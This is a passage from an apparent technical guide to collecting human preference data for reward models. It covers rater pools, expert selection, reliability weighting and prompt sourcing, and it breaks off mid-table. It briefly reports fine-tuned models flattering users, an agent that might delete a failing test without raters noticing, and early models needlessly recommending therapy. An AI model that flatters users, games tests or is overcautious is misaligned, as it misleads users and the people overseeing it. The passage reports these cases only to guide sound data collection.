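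However, the models matched Black raters less often than white raters in all the datasets, and this gap grew slightly when the researchers controlled for the other factors. With those factors held equal, the odds that a model matched a Black rater were about 11% lower than for a white rater. The study measures how well models match each group, which is only indirect evidence of how the groups differ.

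The findings conflict less than they seem to, because demographics can be nearly useless for predicting one rater's choice and still change the outcome of a vote. Suppose that 60% of older people and 40% of younger people prefer A, and that the two groups are the same size. Age then explains only 4% of the variation between individuals, yet the groups have opposite majorities. On current evidence, a collector should expect most disagreement to lie within groups, but still recruit by demographics when the topic plausibly divides those groups, and put at least as much effort into recording each individual's preferences.

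### Why good recruiting is not enough

Even a perfectly representative pool of raters can only choose among the responses it sees. Zhang and colleagues had 21 leading models answer the prompts from their survey. In English, nearly all of the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered. When they drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. A rater who wanted comfort from their faith after a bereavement would usually have chosen among four secular replies.

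They then tested whether training could overcome this. They took PRISM's prompts and had a model pick the response that best fitted one value, like a rater with completely consistent tastes. Models fine-tuned on choices among PRISM's original responses barely moved towards that value. When the choices were instead among four deliberately different responses written by a single model, the fine-tuned models beat the same models before fine-tuning on that value about 70% to 90% of the time. Better recruiting could not have fixed the first dataset, because its responses gave even a consistent rater too little variety to choose from. The same model chose the responses and judged the results, so the figures may be somewhat inflated, but the contrast is large.

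The researchers used such varied responses to build Community Alignment, a public dataset separate from their survey. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The dataset includes subsets for each country that are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but as a whole it isn't representative.

A second problem appears when developers train one reward model on everybody's choices. Suppose that 70% of raters always prefer answer A and 30% always prefer B. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this with a score gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. Training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model then turns the gap into behaviour. For the best possible model under that penalty, and a starting model equally likely to write either answer, the odds are:

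odds of A over B = e^(gap / β) = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

When raters split 70/30 and the penalty weight β is 0.1, the odds in favor of the majority's preferred answer are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. The model gives the minority's preferred answer about 0.02% of the time. The table shows the results for other splits at the same β.

| Raters preferring A | Score gap | Odds of A over B | How often the model writes A |
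|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

Only a β of 1 would reproduce the raters' split. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, which would turn a 70–30 split into odds of more than a billion billion to one.

This limits what recruiting can achieve. Suppose the group that prefers B was 10% of the pool, and the collector raises it to its true 30%. The odds of the model choosing A over B fall from about 3.5 billion to one to 4,800 to one, and users see no difference. On a question like this, a representative pool changes the model's behaviour only if the old pool had the wrong majority or the vote is close.

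Real training is less extreme. It usually stops well short of the best possible model, and starting models are rarely neutral. The prompt may also reveal what kind of user is asking, so the reward model can learn to favour B for those users. Still, finished models behave roughly as the calculation suggests. In dilemmas where Taubenfeld and colleagues' raters split evenly, repeated answers from the same model agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average across 25 models. However, the researchers had told the models to commit to one action, which ruled out balanced advice, and they didn't test whether reward models were the cause.

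### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to give a minority's ratings more weight than its share of the population. This only requires multiplying the loss on each of those ratings during training, but the result is very hard to control. In the 70–30 example, counting each minority rater twice reduces the share of A answers from 99.98% to 82%. Counting each one two and a half times reduces it to 33%, so the model now favors the minority's answer. A small change in weight moves the model from one group's answer to the other's because a weak penalty magnifies small gaps in either direction. Somebody also has to decide which groups deserve extra weight, and people belong to several at once.

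Developers can instead train a separate reward model for each group. Each model needs enough data of its own, so ten groups with 300 raters each would require 3,000 raters. The finished system must also ask for or guess each user's group, which raises privacy problems and invites stereotyping. The choice of groups matters too. Separate models for the five countries in Zhang and colleagues' survey would have captured little, because the disagreement was within each country. Each group's model also has the same problem as a single reward model for everyone. If a group splits 60–40, its minority still gets its preferred answer only 2% of the time.

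A personalised model avoids fixed groups by learning from each individual. PRISM-X is the best test so far, because the people whose ratings trained the model came back to judge it. PRISM-X fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on PRISM, using a version of DPO. For each rater, the system learned a short string of numbers that it placed in front of the prompt. It built these strings from a shared set of components, so that what it learned from one rater could improve its predictions for others with similar tastes. It also learned a generic string for new users. A second model trained on everyone's choices without data on who had made them.

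Raters then compared the first replies of four models without knowing which was which. They chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the untouched Llama model 22.0%, and a model given a written description of the user 17.7%. The 3.3-point gap between the personalised and pooled models was of borderline statistical significance. After longer conversations, raters scored the personalised model about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one, but no longer clearly differed in how often they ranked each first.

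Kirk and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came simply from training on varied human feedback. This is encouraging for collectors who can afford only one model, but it doesn't refute the calculation above, because the experiment measured average satisfaction over conversations that raters chose themselves. A model can do well on that measure even if its answers don't reflect a minority's views on the few questions where groups conflict. Also, only about a third of the original raters returned, and those who liked the first study may have been more likely to come back.

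Personalisation has drawbacks too. Most PRISM raters had held only about six conversations, which provide little information about a person's tastes, and a new user with no ratings gets the generic version. Both fine-tuned models also flattered users more than the original did, by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and raters gave them higher ratings for it. A system that learns what each person likes to hear might increase this flattery over time, although the experiment was too short to show it.

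All of these remedies depend on rater identities, so the identities are worth keeping even if a team plans to train a single reward model. Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness dataset holds 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, by Zhang and colleagues' count, but the public version doesn't identify which rater made each one. As a result, nobody can reweight it, separate its raters into groups or find out whether a divided result came from opposing groups or from individuals who were unsure. PRISM kept pseudonymous rater codes, which made the follow-up possible. Old profiles also remain useful, since 92% of the returning raters agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

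Raters' identities are sensitive, especially when linked to their conversations about religion or politics. Kirk and colleagues got informed consent, searched PRISM for personal details and banned users of the data from trying to identify anyone, but they accept that some risk remains. Having several people rate the same prompt is a cheaper partial measure. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, enough to tell a lopsided split from near agreement without knowing anything about the raters.

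### What papers leave out about their raters

Anyone who reuses a dataset needs to know whose judgments it contains, but published papers often omit this. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. They used a language model to extract the details, after checking that it agreed with their final labels about 80% of the time, roughly as often as two human readers agreed with each other.

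| Detail | Tasks that reported it |
|---|---|
| How the raters were recruited | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items rated | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Raters' training | 18.7% |

The figure for recruitment is high, but a paper counted as reporting it just by saying that its raters were crowdworkers, its own authors or some other group such as students, without giving their country or age. Papers often left out such demographics, and those on subjective matters like hate speech and bias reported them only somewhat more often than the rest. Studies that used people to evaluate models, which resemble preference collection most closely, gave fewer details overall than studies that built datasets. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because the researchers selected papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human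 annotation.

Reporting has improved since 2018, but it didn't improve sharply after 2022, when the field's main conferences introduced a checklist with questions about annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective tasks give raters' age, gender, country of origin and residence, and political orientation where these are relevant. To report much of this without exposing individual raters, a collector can publish totals for the whole pool next to census figures for the population it is supposed to represent.

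## Deciding when raters need expertise

A representative pool of raters can show which of two answers the public prefers, but not whether a proof has a gap or a drug dose is safe. Collectors hire specialists for such questions, and specialists cost much more than crowdworkers. Whether they are worth the cost depends on what errors an answer could contain and whether a careful non-expert would notice them.

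### What specialists can and can't judge

A specialist can catch errors in well-written text, and can tell a sound argument from a bad one that reaches the right answer. Specialists also know their profession's standards. A lawyer, for example, will check that the cases cited in a draft brief are still good law, even if nothing in the draft looks odd.

Adding more non-specialists is a weak substitute for expertise. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people from Prolific check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for accuracy. A single rater was right 75.1% of the time. If raters' errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right only 80.6% of the time. Evidently the raters tended to make mistakes on the same sentences, a problem that adding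 more raters doesn't fix.

Specialists have no special claim to be right about taste or contested values, and they may disagree with each other. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists use the same rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people in distress. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities they rated, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.4. It was worst for suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural background. Three raters are too few to show how common such disagreements are, but averaging their ratings would hide them. If two psychiatrists rate a response 1 and 5, its average is 3, the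 same as if both had rated it 3.

Specialists sometimes disagree because the prompt is ambiguous or lacks context. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors on whether chatbot answers met medical criteria. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine was unsettled. Adding a patient's age and medication to the prompt is often cheaper than hiring a better doctor, but it won't remove most of the disagreement, because these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation.

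### Selecting specialists

Selection usually works best as a series of steps, with the cheapest first.

The first is a credential. In MultiPref, a public dataset of preference pairs, an expert was someone with a graduate degree in the relevant domain, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). *Diverging Preferences* (2024) adds that the raters came from Prolific and that the dataset's makers qualified them by education. A degree is easy to ask about, but it covers too broad a field. A physicist who works on fluids may be little better than an outsider at judging an answer about black holes. When Ansari, Sun and colleagues audited physics tests for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), they matched each problem to someone who worked in its subfield.

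The next step is a work sample, in which the candidate judges a few real pairs from their own field and writes down the reasons for each choice. Some answers should contain a planted error and others should be sound, so that a candidate can't pass by rejecting everything. The planted errors need checking too. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted 34 errors in an AI system's scores for teaching videos, then discarded 8 as invalid, either because the experts had no clear consensus or because nobody could have spotted the error from the video alone.

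A paid trial then has to be long enough to measure accuracy. Suppose good candidates are right on 90% of items with known answers and weak candidates on 75%.

| Trial | Pass mark | Good candidates who pass | Weak candidates who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 8 | 93% | 53% |
| 50 items | 42 | 94% | 9% |

More than half of the weak candidates pass the ten-item trial. A fifty-item trial is expensive when each item takes an hour, so a collector may have to accept a less certain result and rely more on later checks.

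The collector continues those checks throughout the project by slipping in items with known answers and having a second specialist repeat a sample of the work. Dismissing experts only because they are unusually strict or lenient does little to reduce disagreement. In HealthBench, the doctor's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outlying doctors lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that doctors agreed more within their own specialty. But they had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had judged, so this is weak evidence against matching doctors to cases by specialty.

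### How experts and crowdworkers differ on the same items

In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of the 10,461 pairs, so the two pools can be compared directly. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, kept the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, because a split pool has no majority. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, including those where only one pool called a tie. The two pools chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs.

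Jha found much the same in MT-Bench, a set of test conversations rated by both its creators and recruited experts. On 246 items where each group agreed internally, the two groups differed on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Both groups were knowledgeable, so a gap this large can arise without a difference in expertise.

The two experts on each item in MultiPref also disagreed with each other, giving different verdicts 50.1% of the time across the whole dataset. This makes the 9.2% hard to interpret. If experts and crowdworkers judged in exactly the same way, with each person picking the more popular answer 82% of the time and nobody calling a tie, two unanimous pairs of raters would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time by chance. The 9.2% therefore shows how much the labels depend on who supplies them, but not how much of that is due to expertise. It would help to know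 how often one expert disagrees with one crowdworker, but Jha doesn't report this. There was also no answer key to show which pool was right.

Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, because pairs on which raters agree unanimously are probably easier. Across all pairs, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling split pools.

None of this changed the ranking of the six models in each dataset, which was the same whether Jha used the experts' labels or the crowd's. But a ranking uses only averages, so it can stay the same when individual labels change. Suppose that, by the experts' labels, model X beats model Y in 600 of 1,000 comparisons. If the crowd reverses 46 of X's wins and 46 of its losses, X still wins 600. A reward model trained on the crowd's labels would nevertheless learn from all 92 reversed labels.

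How much harm this does depends on where the reversals fall. Random reversals shrink the gaps between scores. A preference that should split 88–12 becomes 81–19, and the gap falls from 2 points to about 1.45, but the better answer still scores higher. Clustered reversals do more harm. If the crowd regularly prefers well-commented code that gives wrong results, the reward model will learn to score such code higher, and its average accuracy may barely drop. Jha conjectures that the disagreement between pools carries over into reward-model training, but didn't train a reward model to measure the effect.

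The ranking also stayed stable partly by luck. Switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, and two neighbouring models in MultiPref were only 0.8 points apart. Jha gives that pair a 38% chance of swapping places, but also reports that resampling the items changed the ranking only 28% of the time. These estimates are inconsistent, because any swap changes the ranking, so the ranking should change at least 38% of the time. Jha's projection that a ten-model ranking has an 86% chance of changing is therefore rough. Still, the choice of pool is more likely to change the order when there are more models and they are closer together.

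Replacing the experts with an AI judge may bring back the crowd's preferences. Jha tested three open-weight models as judges, and all of them agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The reason is unknown. The judges were also inconsistent, changing their verdict on 24% to 45% of items when Jha swapped the order of the two answers. Still, a team that hires specialists because it distrusts the crowd should test its AI judge against the specialists' labels rather than rely on a claim that the judge "agrees with humans".

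### Weighting raters by reliability

Raters also disagree because some of them are careless or out of their depth. If the collector has kept a code for each rater, a training method can estimate who is reliable and give their labels more weight. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this with one number per rater, β, between 0 and 1:

P(rater chooses label y) = β × P(y according to the model) + (1 − β) / K

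K is the number of possible labels. A rater with β = 0 guesses at random, and one with β = 1 labels according to the model's own probabilities. Training adjusts the model and all the β values together, without gold labels. It follows from the formula that each label pulls on the model with this fraction of its normal strength, where P is the probability the model currently gives that label:

strength = βP / (βP + (1 − β) / K)

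Suppose there are three possible labels and the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 20%. That choice then has 84% of its normal influence on training if the rater's β is 0.9, but only 6% if it is 0.1.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had marked as personal attacks or not. With one label per comment, a small language model trained with REALM was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 84.7% with ordinary training. The test favoured REALM because the researchers had built the pool from the 150 workers who agreed most with the gold labels and the 150 who agreed least. On a dataset labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference. A collector who has screened raters well can therefore expect little from it.

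REALM also needs a fixed list of labels, so it doesn't apply directly to reward models. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, offer a version for preference pairs, which adds a reliability value to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here β runs from −1 to 1. The researchers tried the method on 250,249 judgments of which of two faces was older. It put 79.2% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.0% for the plain formula. The dataset's makers had already removed poor workers, and the advantage became large only when the researchers added artificial spammers.

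Both methods assume that one answer is right for everyone, so a rater who consistently prefers short answers will look unreliable in a pool that mostly prefers long ones. Shejole and colleagues' formula can give that rater a negative β, so that each vote for a short answer counts as evidence for the long one.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) showed in *NUTMEG* that standard methods of combining raters' labels can lose minority views. They simulated 150 raters, 20% of whom held different opinions from the rest on some items. The more such items there were, the worse the standard methods got at recovering the minority's labels. The methods also misjudged raters' competence. One standard method's estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with true competence, compared with 0.81 for NUTMEG, which infers a separate label for each group. But NUTMEG requires data on which group each rater belongs to, and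 it treats dissent within a group as error. Most disagreement about preferences seems to lie within demographic groups, so separating raters by demographic group would often still lose minority views.

A method that dismisses the minority view may be dismissing the specialist's. In one of Ghiasvand and colleagues' simulations, one rater was right 90% of the time and two others were each right 10% of the time. Dawid–Skene, a widely used method that estimates each rater's pattern of errors, settled on the wrong consensus. On a set of science questions, a model trained on Dawid–Skene's labels scored 19.4%, compared with 44.9% for one trained on all the labels without weighting and 56.6% for REALM.

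Weighting ratings by each rater's estimated reliability is safest where answers are objectively right or wrong and the collector can check the estimates against items with known answers. On matters of taste, a low reliability score may only mean that the rater disagrees with the majority. It also helps to estimate reliability separately for each subject, because a good chemist may be a poor judge of contracts.

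### When the model knows more than the rater

All of this assumes that somebody in the pool can recognise the right answer. For some tasks, that is no longer a safe assumption even when the raters are leading specialists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. Several of those 49 answers had seemed wrong until the experts rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. The corrected solutions all matched the model's answers.

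Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts. They had physicists review the questions that an OpenAI model had apparently failed on every attempt. The reviewers threw out 86 of the 202 questions because the question or its official answer was defective. The model's score rose from 47% on the full set to 79% on the rest. In a test on condensed matter physics, the reviewers repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one.

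Mistakes in gold labels matter more as models improve. Suppose the gold label is wrong on 5% of items. About 10% of the answers that graders reject are then correct if the model is right 70% of the time, but about 71% are correct if it is right 98% of the time. A reward model trained on these grades would learn to penalise correct answers, and screening raters on the same items would exclude the best ones.

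When a strong model's answer contradicts an expert's gold label, a second expert should see both solutions before anyone marks the model wrong. The collector should also recheck a random sample of the items where the model's answer matches the label. Checking only apparent failures, as Ansari and colleagues did for Humanity's Last Exam, finds label errors that lower the model's score but misses those that raise it.

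Even when a model is more accurate than its raters overall, the raters may be better on some items. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, well above the raters' majority answer. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

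AI help raised it further, to 91.3%, but only when the raters saw search results and quoted evidence without the AI's verdict. When they also saw its verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. As the raters gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also concludes that it is hard to help human judges who know that a system is usually, but not always, right.

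Jain and colleagues' raters weren't specialists. Dong and colleagues tested twelve people with teaching experience, who scored twelve teaching videos first alone and then with an AI system's scores and reasons. Their average error on a five-point scale fell from 0.87 to 0.73. The true gain may be smaller, because the raters were scoring the videos for a second time and the researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. The raters kept some independence from the AI. Given one sound AI score and one with a planted error, they would trust the one with the error less about 77% of the time. Neither experiment tested whether AI help works for specialists judging difficult answers from a leading model, which is what a collector would most want to know.

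Specialists may still be useful for questions that have no answer key. Chandra and colleagues say that AI agents lack physicists' sense of which problems are interesting, though they base this on their own experience rather than measurements. For work with checkable answers, the specialist's job is shifting towards settling conflicts. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that automatic scorers already often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human labels can still improve the scorers.

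### A rule for choosing the pool

A collector can begin by asking whether a careful outsider, given written guidelines and a search engine, could find the most important flaw in an output. If so, trained generalists are enough; otherwise, the task needs specialists. If there is no flaw because people want different things, the collector should recruit the people whose preferences matter for the task.

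| Task | Pool | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, humour, which of two sound answers people like | Crowd, representative if the results should speak for a population | Don't weight by agreement |
| Following instructions, whether a source supports a claim | Trained generalists | Regular items with known answers |
| Proofs, diagnoses, contracts, complex code | Specialists in the subfield | A second specialist on a sample |
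| Professional questions on which experts are divided | Specialists from each school of thought | Keep their labels separate |
| Checkable problems that the model solves as well as specialists do | Automatic checks, then specialists for conflicts | Recheck some agreements too |

Many answers belong in more than one row. For these, the collector can have a different pool of raters judge each dimension.

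If the choice between generalists and specialists is still unclear, a small pilot can settle it. Both pools rate the same 200 pairs, and another specialist judges the pairs where they picked different winners, without knowing who chose what. Suppose there are 18 such pairs and the judge sides with the specialists on 14. Using specialists instead of generalists would correct 14 labels and make 4 wrong, a net gain of 10 in 200, or 5%. If the judge sides with the specialists on only 9, the net gain is zero and the pilot gives no reason to pay for them.

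## Choosing the prompts and responses to be rated

Even well-chosen raters can teach a reward model only about the kinds of material they rate. Thousands of careful judgments on cover letters are little help in scoring a bug fix. The people collecting feedback therefore have to choose which prompts to give raters and which responses to show with each.

### Where prompts come from

Logs of real use are the most direct source of prompts. They include half-finished sentences, pasted documents and requests with too little context, which are usually absent from invented prompts. They also contain private information, so users need to know that their prompts are being collected. OpenAI relied on its notice to Playground users, and Ouyang and colleagues took no prompts from customers who had built the models into their own products. A notice is weak consent, because many people dismiss notices unread.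 Asking people to opt in is better, but it can leave out whole kinds of use. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimated how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that people give to Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. They used only individual accounts whose owners had allowed training on their data, so their estimates exclude work on company accounts.

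Privacy filters also change the mix of tasks. A filter that drops every prompt with a name and address will drop many CVs, medical letters and contracts. Replacing the details with invented ones keeps those tasks in the dataset. OpenAI filtered its training prompts for personal details. Raters usually read test prompts as well, so a collector should filter both.

A few heavy users can dominate a log, for example if one company sends the same template 10,000 times with different product names. OpenAI removed such near-duplicates by looking for prompts with the same long opening. It also capped the number of prompts per user, so no customer could supply more than 0.75% of the customer prompts in the reward model's training set. Templates also distort testing. If 150 of a company's prompts go into the training set and 50 into the test set, the test prompts will closely resemble the training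 prompts, and the reward model's accuracy will look better than it would be for a new customer. Ouyang and colleagues therefore put all of a user's prompts into the same set (training, validation or test).

Logs also reflect the model people were using, because users stop asking for things they find it does badly. Ouyang and colleagues worried that prompts written for InstructGPT would put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated their comparison of the two models with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were much the same, which suggests that this bias was small in their case.

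Prompts written by raters can fill gaps in the logs, such as when a product has no users yet or the privacy filter removes a topic. However, people asked to invent a task probably tend to write short, self-contained ones. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with raising the question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. Someone who has just expressed an opinion may prefer the response that agrees with it. A second person could judge instead, but this is impractical for long conversations, where the rater has to choose a reply before writing the next message.

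Public datasets are cheap, but their makers usually collected them for another purpose. The InstructGPT experiments are historical evidence of how much this can matter. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, using about a million examples for each. Both are public collections of standard language-processing tasks phrased as instructions. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

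This comparison exaggerates the effect of the prompts, because InstructGPT had also been through RLHF. A fairer comparison uses the version that OpenAI had only fine-tuned on written answers to about 13,000 prompts. That version still beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time and the T0 model about 73%, with little more than 1% as many examples. Ouyang and colleagues think this is because public datasets favoured tasks a computer could mark and had too little variety. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, because the answers differed too. Public datasets have also become broader since 2022, but coding agents seem to have a similar problem. Johnston and colleagues cite SWE-chat, a dataset of open-source developers' real sessions with coding agents, in which the developers often corrected the agent and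 the work often differed from benchmark tasks.

The last source is tasks built to expose weaknesses. One example from Lambert is a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can make a preference pair from this without a rater by generating one poem with the rule and one without it, then storing the first as the preferred response. Such tasks work well for improving a known weakness, but they are deliberately unusual. If they make up too much of the data, the model may treat ordinary users as if they were testing it, much as Anthropic's early models recommended therapy to people with minor complaints.

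For a model already in use, I expect most prompts to come from logs, with raters writing the kinds of prompts that the logs lack. Tasks aimed at the model's weaknesses should be tagged so that the collector can count them separately.

### When the prompts don't match real use

People use different AI products for very different tasks. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages in a study of ChatGPT described by United Nations University, but 35% of Claude use in February 2026, according to The Decoder. A dataset whose mix of tasks suits one product may therefore be a poor match for another.

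Suppose 5% of the collected prompts are about coding, but coding is 40% of the product's use. The reward model picks the right response for 60% of the coding pairs and 80% of the others. Its accuracy is 79% on the collected prompts but would be 72% in real use.

The collector can correct the estimate by weighting the prompts, in the same way as an unbalanced rater pool:

weight = share of real use / share of collected prompts

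Each coding prompt gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, and each of the others gets 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63. The weighted accuracy is then 72%, as it should be. But the estimate now depends heavily on 500 coding prompts, which makes it less precise. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights add up to 10,000, and their squares add up to 500 × 8² + 9,500 × 0.63², or about 35,800. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000² / 35,800, or about 2,800. If results vary about equally within both kinds of prompt, the weighted average is about as precise as one from 2,800 prompts collected in the right proportions.

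Developers can use the same weights in training. This gives coding more influence on the reward model, but it adds no information about coding beyond what the 500 prompts contain. With a weight of 8, the reward model may also memorise those prompts. Collecting more coding prompts is usually better. Another 1,000 would raise the effective sample from 2,800 to about 6,900, though the dataset would grow by only 10%.

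Deciding what to count as real use is harder. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens those users received from Codex and ChatGPT combined. Among users on company plans, the figures were 17.3% and 63.3%. Agent work would therefore make up a much smaller part of the dataset if the collector counted people rather than tokens. Counting requests is a reasonable starting point, because reinforcement learning usually draws one prompt at a time. The collector can then add more of the tasks where a mistake would be serious.

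### What people use models for now

On ChatGPT's individual plans, the most common uses are practical guidance, writing and seeking information, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Making, finding or analysing images and other media has grown to 7.8% of messages. At work, people are more than twice as likely as elsewhere to ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task. These figures exclude company accounts and Codex, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says they probably understate business and technical use.

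In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) classified what people got from Claude in ordinary chats and in Cowork, its agent for office tasks. The main product was an explanation in 17% of conversations, a document or report in 15%, guidance in 11%, and code or other technical work in about a sixth.

Claude Code, a coding agent, is used for a different mix of tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. About 56% involved writing, fixing, testing or orchestrating code, 17% operating software, 14% planning or exploring, and 13% analysing data or writing prose. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19% over the period, so a prompt set that matched the October sessions would have contained about 1.7 times as much debugging as the April sessions did. A product's own recent logs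 are therefore a better guide than published averages, and the collector should recalculate the weights every few months.

The tasks are also getting longer. Johnston and colleagues estimated that 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one task in December 2025 that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, that share had risen to 25.6%. The times are rough because a model estimated them from the text of the requests, but the increase is too large to be just estimation error.

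Such work takes raters a long time to judge. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, and in each turn Claude takes around ten actions and writes about 2,400 words. At 240 words a minute, a rater needs 40 minutes to read one session and 80 to compare two, not counting time spent running code. People who commission such work have the same difficulty. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

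A collector could show raters only the finished product and the results of automatic tests. This saves time but hides how the agent produced the work, so a rater may not notice that the agent deleted a failing test. The collector could instead split a session into single turns and show raters the state of the work before each one. Taking these turns at random from the middle of sessions would make the dataset too easy, because in Johnston and colleagues' data, the first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work.

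Raters can't always wait while responses are generated. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. For tasks this long, the collector has to generate the responses in advance.

### Matching use is not enough

A dataset can have realistic prompts and still leave a reward model weak at much of its job. Arena is a public website where visitors type their own prompts, see two models' answers and vote for one or call a tie. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets, in the same way each time, and compared them on seven tests. The one trained on about 100,000 Arena votes was the best at predicting human preferences, with a score of 69.4. But it did poorly on several other tests:

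| Test | Arena votes | Best single dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human preferences | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| RewardBench 2 (hard questions, including facts, maths and exact instructions) | 52.2 | 66.7 |
| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness, including picking the best of several responses) | 57.3 | 74.2 |
| RM-Bench (small errors, and resistance to style) | 58.4 | 73.5 |

The human-preference test also consists of Arena votes, so the reward model had an advantage there. It was weak elsewhere probably partly because of the voters, who may like a well-presented answer without checking its facts. The datasets also differ in size, so the prompts and voters can't explain all of the difference. Still, a collector who wants a reward model to recognise errors shouldn't rely on popular votes alone, even from real users with real requests.

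### Which model should write the responses

Developers generally prefer on-policy data, meaning judgments of responses written by the model they are training or a closely related one, because models make different mistakes. Suppose raters compared answers from an old model that often got dates wrong, and the reward model learned to penalise wrong dates. The new model gets dates right but pads its answers, and the old data contains few comparisons between padded and concise answers. Reinforcement learning will then change the new model's behaviour in ways the raters rarely judged.

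The same problem appears during training, because the model's responses change as it learns. Teams therefore collect feedback in rounds. Meta, for example, collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Lambert describes data companies delivering preference data in weekly batches, which lets a developer switch to a newer model partway through a contract. Teams should record the exact model version with each response so they can later tell which pairs are out of date.

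How much on-policy data matters is less certain. Lambert says the need for it is not well documented, although he thinks it particularly important for RLHF. Liu and colleagues' results are some evidence that old responses can still be useful. They trained reward models on 26 million pairs from public datasets, and few of those responses can have come from the models later trained with the reward models. Yet reinforcement learning with one of these reward models raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, from 40.0 to 52.3 on four tests of open-ended answers. They didn't compare this with on-policy data, which might have done better. A collector who can afford only a few thousand pairs has a stronger reason to keep them on-policy, since a small dataset can't cover the range of responses that different models produce.

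### How many responses, and how different

Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs, but InstructGPT's overfitting showed that such pairs are strongly correlated. There are 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 ways to rank nine responses without ties, or about 2 to the power of 18.5. A full ranking therefore carries no more information than about 18.5 independent yes-or-no answers.

| Responses | Pairs | Equivalent yes-or-no answers, at most | Answers per response read |
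|---|---|---|---|
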